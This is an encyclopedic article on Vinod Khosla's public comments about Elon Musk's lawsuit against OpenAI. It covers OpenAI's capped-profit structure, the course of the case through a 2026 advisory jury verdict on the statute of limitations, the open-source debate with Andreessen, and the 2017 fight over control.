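# Vinod Khosla's comments on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

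## OpenAI, Khosla's investment and the course of Musk's lawsuit

Vinod Khosla is an American venture capitalist who co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and later founded Khosla Ventures, the first venture firm to invest in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, claiming that it had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had funded. Between 2024 and 2026, Khosla publicly attacked the lawsuit and defended OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure. He has money at stake and knows some of the events he describes only second-hand, but the 2026 trial produced documents and sworn testimony relevant to many of his claims.

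### A nonprofit with a for-profit arm

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in late 2015. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, for everyone's benefit. Musk saw OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind. Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, according to text messages described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk eventually gave about $38 million.

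According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, the founders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They discussed adding a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it, and the two sides still describe that quarrel very differently. Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and resigned from the board in February 2018, writing as he left that he would keep paying the nonprofit's rent.

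On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced that it had set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to solve its funding problem. The subsidiary, which OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company, could take investors' money and give employees something like shares. OpenAI (2019) described how the subsidiary would be controlled and how its profits would be capped, the two features that matter most for the later dispute.

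The nonprofit's board kept control. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their own financial interest, even if that meant losing some or all of their stake. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake in the company at any one time, and those members could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

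The cap limited what each investor could receive to a fixed multiple of the original investment, and any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. OpenAI negotiated it in advance with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds, as the risk fell. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed, while remaining committed to the mission.

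Venture investments rarely return a hundred times the original stake, and critics immediately objected to how high the cap was. TechCrunch calculated that an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion, and reported a worry that the change would make OpenAI no different from other AI startups. OpenAI replied, in effect, that if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed investors and staff, so most of that value would still go to the nonprofit.

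### Khosla's investment

Fortune (2019) named Khosla Ventures as one of the initial backers under the 100-fold cap on returns, along with a charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion. Khosla gave these terms in a March 2026 interview, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘He wanted to be CEO’* as the trial opened. He said the investment was twice as large as any other first investment he had made in 40 years. He also said he had sent his fund's investors a letter of apology, the only one in about 20 years of running the firm, telling them he was going ahead although he realised how foolhardy the investment looked.

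Under the 2019 terms, Khosla Ventures could receive at most 100 times its $50 million investment, or $5 billion. Had the stake earned $8 billion, the other $3 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. An investment of $50 million at a $1 billion valuation corresponds to about a twentieth of the company, so the cap would begin to apply at a valuation of roughly $100 billion. The threshold would be higher in practice, because each later round of funding shrinks the earlier investors' share. Even $100 billion was a distant prospect for a laboratory of around 100 people in 2019. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, but the cap no longer existed, because in October 2025 the company had converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares.

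Published accounts date Khosla's investment to either 2018 or 2019. They may differ because an investor can commit to a deal months before it closes. OpenAI listed Khosla Ventures among its investors in an announcement on 11 March 2019, so the firm had committed by then, but OpenAI did not give a closing date there. In either case, Khosla invested after Musk had left OpenAI's board.

### From 26 claims to two

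Musk first sued in a California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024. He withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. The federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. The main defendants were OpenAI; Altman, its chief executive; and Brockman, its president. Musk also sued Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, alleging that it had aided the other defendants' wrongdoing.

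The case shrank steadily. Musk originally pleaded 26 claims, by the count that OpenAI (2026) gave in a court filing of 10 April. Three of them were derivative claims, in which a plaintiff sues on behalf of an organisation and any recovery goes to it. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all three because Musk, a former donor and former director, had no standing to sue for the nonprofit. She also refused his request of November 2024 for an order to block an early version of OpenAI's restructuring. Four claims against OpenAI remained by April 2026: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. Musk dropped the two fraud claims on the eve of trial. (Lichtenberg's statement that he dropped 24 claims at that point runs together a process that took well over a year.)

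Breach of charitable trust means using assets given for a charitable purpose for something else. To win on this claim, Musk had to show that his gifts had created a charitable trust. His lawyers relied on messages from 2015, in which he told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had given the money without conditions. In his unjust enrichment claim, Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had gained at the charity's expense in a way the law should undo.

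Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Lichtenberg that donors who dislike how a charity later spends their gift can generally do nothing except stop giving. The exception is a donor whom the charity deceived at the time of the gift. By dropping his fraud claims before trial, Musk gave up the claims that fit this exception most directly.

### What Musk asked for

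Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 the judge had directed him to state what remedies he wanted. According to OpenAI's filing, he asked only for disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains, of more than $100 billion, which the OpenAI nonprofit would pay to Musk himself. His expert witness, Paul Wazzan, calculated the nonprofit's part by multiplying the current value of the for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he attributed to Musk's contributions.

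On 7 April Musk replaced this with a new set of requests. He now asked that any money go to the nonprofit, that Altman lose his seat on its board, and that both Altman and Brockman lose their posts as officers. He also asked the court to undo the October 2025 restructuring and to retain authority to hold OpenAI to its original charter commitments in future product releases and fundraising.

OpenAI objected that no evidence supported the new demands and that they amounted to the derivative suit the judge had already dismissed. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the complaint had always been essentially about returning the money to the charity. That is hard to reconcile with the exchanges OpenAI quoted from a hearing on 13 March. Musk's trial lawyer confirmed there that he sought the same remedy on all four claims, and he did not object when the judge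 concluded that Musk wanted no other kind. OpenAI did concede that the January notice contained a standard line reserving the right to seek further relief. The filing is one party's argument, but its quotations are good evidence that Musk limited the lawsuit to recovering money for the charity only late in the case.

Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the new demands still stood when the trial opened. Wazzan traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, while Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that up to $150 billion was at stake.

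### Trial, verdict and appeal

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026 and the trial lasted three weeks. Musk testified first, over three days. Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified, as did two former OpenAI directors who had taken part in the board's brief dismissal of Altman in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers divided the case into two phases. Nine jurors heard the evidence on liability, and she alone would hear the evidence on remedies. The jury's verdict was advisory, which left the decision to her.

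The case was decided on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. The period starts when the claimant knows, or should know, of the harm. The limit for breach of charitable trust was three years, so Musk's claim was too late if the period began before August 2021, three years before the federal filing. OpenAI argued that everything Musk complained of happened before then, since his direct donations had ended in 2017 and the for-profit company was created in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). She left the jury to decide when Musk learned of the alleged breach, which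 was a disputed question of fact.

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May. Wazzan was about an hour into his testimony on remedies when the clerk interrupted to announce a verdict, less than two hours after deliberations had started. The jury had stopped at the first question on its form, finding unanimously that both claims were filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and immediately dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

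The jury therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly. It also never reached OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", in which the company accused Musk of trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

Both sides have overstated what the verdict means. Musk wrote that he had lost "on a calendar technicality" and that Altman and Brockman had unquestionably stolen a charity. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision substantive and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The jury rejected part of Musk's account by finding that, years before he sued, he knew or should have known about the conduct he complained of, but it did not decide whether that conduct was wrong. The verdict therefore supports defenders of OpenAI's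 for-profit structure, such as Khosla, only on the point that Musk sued too late.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but his prospects look limited. The judge suggested as much when she called the deadline a factual issue and said that substantial evidence supported the jury. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, took her remarks as a sign of an uphill battle. Appeals courts readily correct errors of law but seldom overturn findings of fact. The jury's advisory role adds some uncertainty. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the unanimous vote may carry less weight there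 than an ordinary jury's would, and the appeal would have to address the judge's own ruling. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and it is unclear how far the appeal has progressed.

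## What Khosla said about the lawsuit, and the dispute over openness

Khosla first commented on the lawsuit on 2 March 2024, two days after Musk filed it. He wrote on X, which Musk owns, that the suit felt like "a bit of sour grapes". He said Musk had not got in early enough or stayed committed, and now had "a rival effort", meaning xAI, the AI company Musk started in 2023. Quartz quoted the rest of the post as "if you can't innovate, litigate and that's what we have here". Khosla added that the "Elon of old" would be building with OpenAI to reach the same goal.

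The American Bazaar (2024) quoted two companion posts. In one, Khosla called lawsuits like this "a massive distraction" from reaching AGI. In the other, he said that his firm had written the first venture cheque and had "never felt misled by Sam or the company". This is first-hand testimony about Khosla's own dealings, but it does not show whether Altman was candid with Musk. Khosla Ventures bought a stake in a for-profit company on negotiated terms, while Musk complained about what had become of his gifts to a nonprofit.

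The weakest part of Khosla's first post was the phrase "not getting in early enough." Jason Calacanis, an investor and podcast host, objected that Musk "was a founder!", and Musk replied to him, "Vinod doesn't know what he is talking about here." Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, presented this reply as being about Musk's departure from OpenAI, but the order of posts in Quartz shows that it was about the founding. Musk was right about the founding, but he did not address the charge that he had failed to stay committed.

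### The thread of 6 March

On 5 March, OpenAI (2024) published its own account of the quarrel, with several of Musk's old emails. The next day Khosla posted a numbered thread of at least eleven parts, which he opened by quoting Musk's remark about him. Gairola (2024) reproduced much of it for the news site Benzinga. Khosla argued that:

- Musk had promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide of an initial $1 billion, then went back on his word and left because OpenAI would not merge with Tesla.
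- The lawsuit was an attempt to soothe "a bruised ego", because no one had wanted Musk to run OpenAI.
- OpenAI could not pursue AGI without large sums of money, and a for-profit subsidiary was the only way to keep the nonprofit mission.
- Other nonprofits own all or part of a business, and Khosla named Bosch, Ikea, Mozilla and Novo Nordisk among his examples.
- Musk himself had pressed the point that OpenAI needed vastly more funding to compete with Google and DeepMind.
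- Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder, had told Musk early on that the organisation would share less of its science as it got closer to its goal.
- A 10% chance of changing the world had justified a 90% chance of failure, since his firm could lose only its stake but might make a hundred times as much.

He ended by praising Musk's achievements at Tesla and SpaceX, although he thought there were better solutions than the ones Musk's tunnelling and brain-implant companies offered.

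Much of Khosla's thread follows OpenAI's post of the day before. His account of the $1 billion promise is close to an email that OpenAI had just released, and he used the same Sutskever quotation that OpenAI had chosen. His agreement on those points therefore adds little to OpenAI's evidence. He spoke from direct knowledge only about his reasons for investing.

### "You can't sue your way to AGI"

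In the third post of his 2024 thread, Khosla wrote that "you can't sue your way to AGI!" and suggested that Musk take his own advice. Musk had made a similar remark about Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, which sued NASA in August 2021 for awarding SpaceX a $2.9 billion contract to build a lunar lander. Asked about the case at the Code Conference, Musk said, "You cannot sue your way to the moon," however good the lawyers. *Elon Musk scorns Jeff Bezos' lawsuit on NASA moon lander* dates the interview to 28 September.

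A few days later, Khosla repeated the line on television, telling Bloomberg Technology that Musk "can't sue his way into AGI" (transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on Elon Musk lawsuit*). The interview dates from 11 March 2024. Bloomberg's programme notes, *Reddit's IPO, Bitcoin's Rise, and SVB's Collapse*, place it in an episode about bitcoin passing $72,000 for the first time, an event that Bloomberg Intelligence's *Bitcoin Tops $72,000* (2024) covered that day. Khosla slightly misremembered the original, saying that Blue Origin had sued SpaceX and that Musk had made his remark in a tweet.

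On 13 December 2024, after Musk had asked the federal court to block the early version of the restructuring, OpenAI used Khosla's line "You can't sue your way to AGI" without crediting him. It added that Musk should be "competing in the marketplace rather than the courtroom".

The taunt had drawn a fair objection in 2021, when a spokesperson for Amazon's satellite project produced a list of SpaceX's own lawsuits, including a 2014 case against the US Air Force over a launch contract awarded without competition (Mashayekhi, 2021, *Bezos hits back at Musk, calls out SpaceX lawsuits*). Musk replied that SpaceX had sued "to be *allowed* to compete", whereas Blue Origin "is suing to stop competition". Blue Origin lost its case against NASA that November (Morris, 2021, *Blue Origin loses legal fight with NASA over SpaceX’s lunar lander contract*).

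Musk's distinction is a more useful test than the slogan, and his suit against OpenAI does poorly on it. He asked the court to stop a competitor's restructuring, and later to undo it and remove the competitor's two top executives. But unlike Blue Origin, which sued as a losing bidder, Musk sued as a donor who said a charity had misused his money. A donor with a sound claim does not lose it by later entering the same industry.

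### The argument from rivalry

OpenAI made Khosla's "sour grapes" argument at greater length. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the claims might stem from Musk's "regrets about not being involved with the company today". *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) describes a court filing in which OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had seen the company's advances and "now wants that success for himself". They also feared that he would use discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents, to study OpenAI's technology. OpenAI called the case harassment aimed at slowing it down and giving xAI an advantage in *The truth Elon left out*.

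Good circumstantial evidence supports this. Musk sued about a year after starting xAI, and Lichtenberg noted that a victory could have jeopardised OpenAI's possible stock-market listing. Musk's decision in April 2026 to direct any award to the nonprofit makes it less likely that he wanted the money, but he may still have wanted to hurt a rival. OpenAI would have been easier to compete with without Altman, Brockman and its new share structure, whoever received the damages.

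A rival can still bring a sound claim. Whether OpenAI misused a charitable gift depends on the terms of Musk's gift and what OpenAI did with it, not on why he sued. His motive is, however, a reason to be careful with his testimony about what he understood years earlier, and a reason for a court to look hard at remedies that would benefit his own company. Likewise, Khosla's stake in OpenAI is a reason to check what he says, but does not make it false.

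Attention to Musk's motives could still damage his case. In *Three thoughts on the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted the for-profit transition undone but warned that Musk would lose if the trial became a referendum on him rather than on OpenAI's founders.

Taken literally, "if you can't innovate, litigate" was also wrong about Musk, who was doing both. Khosla more or less conceded this nine days after the original post, when he said in the Bloomberg interview that Musk was hiring great people and building technology, "which is the right way to compete".

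He was warmer still two years later, when Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked him how he had come to invest in OpenAI. In the transcript, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (Fortune, 7 March 2026), he called himself "an admirer of Elon as an entrepreneur" and credited Musk with making electric vehicles happen and pioneering private spaceflight. He said Musk was taking part in the AI race "the right way", with courage and boldness, although xAI was far behind. But he said again that Musk had gone back on the $1 billion pledge and seemed to have wanted OpenAI as a "private fiefdom", while admitting that he "wasn't privy" to the battles before his own investment.

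The two men had not made peace. Business Today (2026) reported that in January 2026 Khosla accused Musk of wanting "white America great again" and urged employees of Tesla, SpaceX and X to leave for companies that Khosla's firm backs. His praise in March was for Musk's record of building companies, which he had also praised at the end of the 2024 thread.

### Should OpenAI's research be open?

In *Elon Musk makes a good point*, the journalist Mathew Ingram argued that Musk was right to ask what had happened to OpenAI's early commitments to share its work, even if "naked self-interest" drove him. Ingram wrote that those commitments had undoubtedly helped OpenAI raise money. In his first complaint, Musk asked the court to order OpenAI to open its research and technology to the public. This led to an argument about open source, the practice of publishing software so that anyone can use, study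 and modify it.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started the argument by replying to Khosla's "massive distraction" post. "Vinod is lobbying to ban open source," he wrote. On 2 March, Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He said AI was "more serious for national security" and that the United States was in a "tech economic war with China" that it had to win.

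The next day Andreessen took the comparison literally. If AI were like atomic technology in 1943, he reasoned, a laboratory such as OpenAI would need strict staff vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He said Chinese agents could bribe cleaners to plug storage devices into laptops, and he assumed that China was already downloading American AI research every night. If so, secrecy would keep the work from American researchers and small companies but not from China.

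Andreessen did not accept the comparison himself. "Of course every part of this is absurd," he added, because "AI isn't nukes, it's math", and he argued that companies of any size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to work on it. A bomb requires scarce materials as well as knowledge, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run a published AI model. This difference supports Khosla's position as much as Andreessen's, because it makes AI harder to contain but also means that publishing a model gives away nearly everything needed to use it.

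The two sides nearly agreed on security. Musk joined in to say that a state "certainly" could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. He had worried about this at OpenAI in July 2017, when he forwarded an article about China's AI plans with the comment, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Khosla agreed that the government should provide and require cyber protection for all state-of-the-art AI. That is a reasonable answer to Andreessen, since weak security is usually a reason to improve it. It also implies that closed development gives only limited protection until security improves. Andreessen called his claim about nightly downloads an assumption and offered no evidence for it.

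Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, raised a different objection. "No one is asking for closed-source AI to be banned," he wrote, but some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI, some of them citing military and economic security. Confino linked this to a wider suspicion that the largest companies use safety and security arguments to get rules that protect their lead.

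How far this applies to Khosla depends on what he wanted to restrict. For the most advanced AI systems, he wanted export controls as tight as those on nuclear technology, as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI export controls*. In almost all other areas, including AI that is not state of the art, he told Bloomberg he was "still a big fan of open source", according to CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*. In October 2024 he told Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, that the ban on open-sourcing he favoured would cover "only state-of-the-art models". Albergotti also credited him with pioneering open-source software at Sun Microsystems.

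Andreessen's charge was therefore too broad. LeCun's description fits better, because Khosla did want to limit open-source AI and defended the limit on national security grounds, although he also wanted export controls and compulsory cyber protection for closed systems. His exception for the most advanced models covered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which Musk claimed was already AGI. It would therefore have protected the most valuable thing OpenAI had, and with it the value of Khosla's shares. But his concern about China predated the lawsuit. At a conference in December 2023, he had said that the AI race would decide whether the United States or China held political influence over the world.

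Khosla's other argument was that Musk had accepted secrecy from the start. In the email that OpenAI released, Sutskever told Musk that it would "make sense to start being less open" as their work neared its goal. Sutskever explained that OpenAI's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied, "Yup." This reply is the best evidence against Musk on openness, because it shows that he agreed at the time to the policy he later asked a court to reverse.

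The email is less helpful to OpenAI's reputation. In the main text of its post, OpenAI cut off Sutskever's sentence just before a parenthesis in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment. So at least one founder privately saw full openness as a temporary policy that was useful for hiring. Musk can hardly say this misled him, since he had read the email and agreed with it. Donors and recruits who knew only OpenAI's public statements have a stronger complaint.

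*After Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, in Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter, also criticized OpenAI for needing to be near enough to AGI to justify withholding its research, yet far enough away to keep earning profits for Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology ended once OpenAI reached AGI. The two positions are compatible, because Sutskever had written only of getting closer to AGI, and OpenAI was clearly closer in 2024 than when he wrote. But he named no point at which sharing should stop, so OpenAI had to choose one. By the time it stopped publishing its largest models, it also had a commercial reason to keep them closed.

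## Did Musk break his promise and leave because he was denied control?

Khosla's harshest charges were that Musk broke the $1 billion promise over Tesla, sued out of wounded pride, and left the team "stranded", as Khosla put it in the thread that Gairola reproduced. If Khosla is right on every point, Musk helped cause the change he sued over, since OpenAI turned to investors after Musk, its largest donor, stopped his regular gifts.

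By 2026 Khosla had changed his explanation slightly and no longer gave Tesla as the reason Musk had reneged. In the interview that Lichtenberg reported, he said Musk did so "because he wanted to be in control, as far as I can tell." He advised taking his account of the internal battles, which he had not witnessed, "with a grain of salt".

Musk testified that he had given money to a charity and expected it to remain one. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he said he could accept a for-profit subsidiary if it served the nonprofit and capped its investors' returns, though he added under questioning that this depended on how high the cap was. He said he lost trust in his co-founders in 2017, when he began to think they wanted shares for themselves. They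 then reassured him that OpenAI would continue as a nonprofit, and he kept paying its rent until 2020.

### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million. In late 2015, Musk told them that this would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce a $1 billion commitment. "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," he wrote, as quoted by Fortune (2024). OpenAI then announced that its donors had "committed $1 billion".

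Most of the promised money never came. OpenAI (2025) said in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial that it received about $133.2 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Musk gave about $38 million of that, and others gave roughly $95 million. Taken literally, his promise required him to give about $905 million, and he gave about 4% of that.

At trial William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk whether he had contributed anywhere near $1 billion. Musk said he had begun to lose trust in the team, and had also given his ideas and reputation: "Without me, it would not exist." The judge told him to answer the question. "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). In 2023 he had claimed on X to have given $100 million.

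In Musk's defence, his email set no deadline, and OpenAI could not have spent $1 billion by 2017. According to Brockman's notes from that November, OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and more money would not speed up the work. But $150 million was still more than donors gave in total over five years. Musk also complained, according to the same notes, that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. That was a reasonable grievance against the other donors, but Musk had promised to make up such a shortfall, so Khosla is right that he did not keep his word.

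### The fight over control

Musk had doubts about a pure nonprofit from the start. In November 2015 he told Altman that a standard company "with a parallel nonprofit" was probably better. By July 2017 he thought the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now", according to a text that Brockman sent to Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who acted as a go-between. In August OpenAI's software beat leading players of the video game *Dota 2* in one-on-one matches. Musk called this "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and the founders spent the following six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

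OpenAI published much of the correspondence in December 2024. On 4 September 2017, Zilis reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60% of the shares. About a week later, Musk proposed appointing four directors himself, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would share three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly" as the board grew to 12 members, or more likely 16. On 15 September, his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered the proposed company as a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI's for-profit arm took the same legal form in 2025.

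Musk told the jury that he had meant his majority stake to shrink as new investors joined. The email supports his account of the plan, but its rules gave the other founders good reason to worry. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked any newcomer and preserved his board majority for as long as he wanted.

Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control to the early days. *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports his testimony that when the others asked what would happen if Musk died, Musk suggested he might pass control to his children. Altman also testified that Musk had at first wanted 90% of the equity (CP24, 2026). The messages from September show him asking for 50% to 60%. The 90% figure rests on Altman's word, though it could have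 been an opening bid that Musk had dropped by September.

Khosla's statement that "no one wanted him running" OpenAI is too strong. Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before. They had been willing to give up equity and personal control to work with Musk, but drew back because his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Khosla also left out Altman's own ambition. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and said that his reasons kept changing.

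Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them either to leave and start something of their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. He testified that his co-founders had gone back on what they had agreed. Their email partly supports this, since they admitted changing their minds at the last moment.

### Tesla and Musk's departure

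Musk threatened to withhold his money before he proposed joining OpenAI to Tesla, so Khosla's 2024 claim that Musk reneged "simply because" of Tesla does not fit the order of events. The Tesla idea came up after the September talks had failed. According to OpenAI's March 2024 post, Musk forwarded an email in early February 2018 in which someone else suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and he called the suggestion "exactly right".

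OpenAI's later timeline overstates how set Musk was on a merger with Tesla. According to the timeline, he said in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla". In his email of 31 January, Musk did predict "certain failure relative to Google", but he named two possible remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". He wrote that OpenAI would need far larger donations and a stronger board to expand.

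Musk had also been less insistent on his own position a few months earlier. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, he was "super supportive" of a new attempt to raise donations and offered to "diminish my own title" if that would attract a donor. This is hard to reconcile with Khosla's portrayal of Musk as someone who would stay only if he was in control. By the end of January, however, Musk was unhappy with OpenAI's management and said he would either become much more involved or reduce his role to almost nothing. He resigned on 20 February.

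The dispute over control ended the for-profit talks and was probably a major reason Musk left. But the reason he gave in writing near the end was that OpenAI could not match Google's resources. According to Daily Journal's summary of his testimony, he also complained that his co-founders would not give him a fair share of the equity. Khosla's explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete.

"Stranded" is harder to defend. Musk's quarterly gifts of $5 million did stop, and OpenAI says that Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, stepped in to cover salaries and running costs. Altman testified that Musk's exit raised doubts about OpenAI's funding and fears that he might take revenge. But Musk paid just under $10 million in rent after he left the board, about a quarter of his total donations. Altman also said the departure boosted morale among employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" style,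 according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

The Verge's *Musk insists he wasn't kneecapping OpenAI* reported Musk's testimony that, as far as he knew, ending his donations had not stopped OpenAI from paying for anything critical. In December 2018 Altman told him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two more years, "even with aggressive growth". Some of that money may have come from the first investors, including Khosla, who had committed by then. Musk left OpenAI short of the billions it wanted, but other donors kept it running.

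### Brockman's notes

Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained during the case. Gonzalez Rogers quoted them at length in the U.S. District Court's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which sent the dispute to trial. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

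After Musk's ultimatum, Altman told him that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman told him through Zilis that he would like to continue with it. But on 6 November Brockman recorded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit public benefit corporation. He wrote that if they became one within three months of saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. Brockman thought converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

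OpenAI answered by publishing longer extracts. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time, and OpenAI says they never accepted. On this reading, Brockman was explaining why he should not make a false promise. The fuller text supports this reading, because right after the line about a lie, he wrote that they should instead say they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise.

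Part of the problem remains despite this context. Brockman wrote that in November they told Musk they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". This describes a plan for the near future rather than a promise never to create a company, and Altman testified that no founder ever made such a promise, according to The Mendocino Voice. But what they told Musk left out what Brockman and Sutskever had concluded they really wanted. OpenAI says that Musk and his staff already knew their preference. In January 2018 Brockman was still writing to Musk that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit".

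Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive. This was not a finding that he did, since a judge at that stage must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the party opposing the motion. The notes mattered most to the fraud claims, which Musk dropped before trial.

OpenAI's extracts also weaken Musk's account. His lawyers had quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor", and the judge repeated the phrase in her order. In the full notes of that September 2017 call, Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and also a company of some kind, though he said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". He was considering alternatives to a pure nonprofit, but he was not agreeing to a for-profit on any terms his co-founders chose.

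### What Musk knew about the for-profit arm

On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a term sheet, a short document setting out the main terms for investing in the planned subsidiary OpenAI LP. Altman testified that he had already gone through the plan and its documents with Musk in a meeting, according to Lopatto's (2026) live trial coverage for The Verge. Altman said that Musk raised no objection but declined to invest because Musk no longer put money into startups he did not control.

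Musk told the jury that he had read only a prominent warning at the top of the term sheet, which advised investors to view their money in the spirit of a donation. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* quoted him as saying that he did not "read the fine print". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Savitt suggested this differed from what Musk had said under oath before the trial.

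Birchall read the document more carefully. According to Lopatto (2026), he emailed Zilis that it was a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and hard to reconcile with a story about a "noble cause for humanity". He testified that he never discussed the term sheet with Musk. His reaction shows that an attentive reader could see what OpenAI was proposing, but it doesn't show that Musk saw it.

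In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. He wrote that "Reid and Vinod" had led the first investment round and that all investors were clear they "should never expect a profit". Khosla's hope of a hundredfold return seems to conflict with this assurance, unless Altman was warning that investors would probably lose everything. But Musk could easily have taken him to mean that they were not investing for profit.

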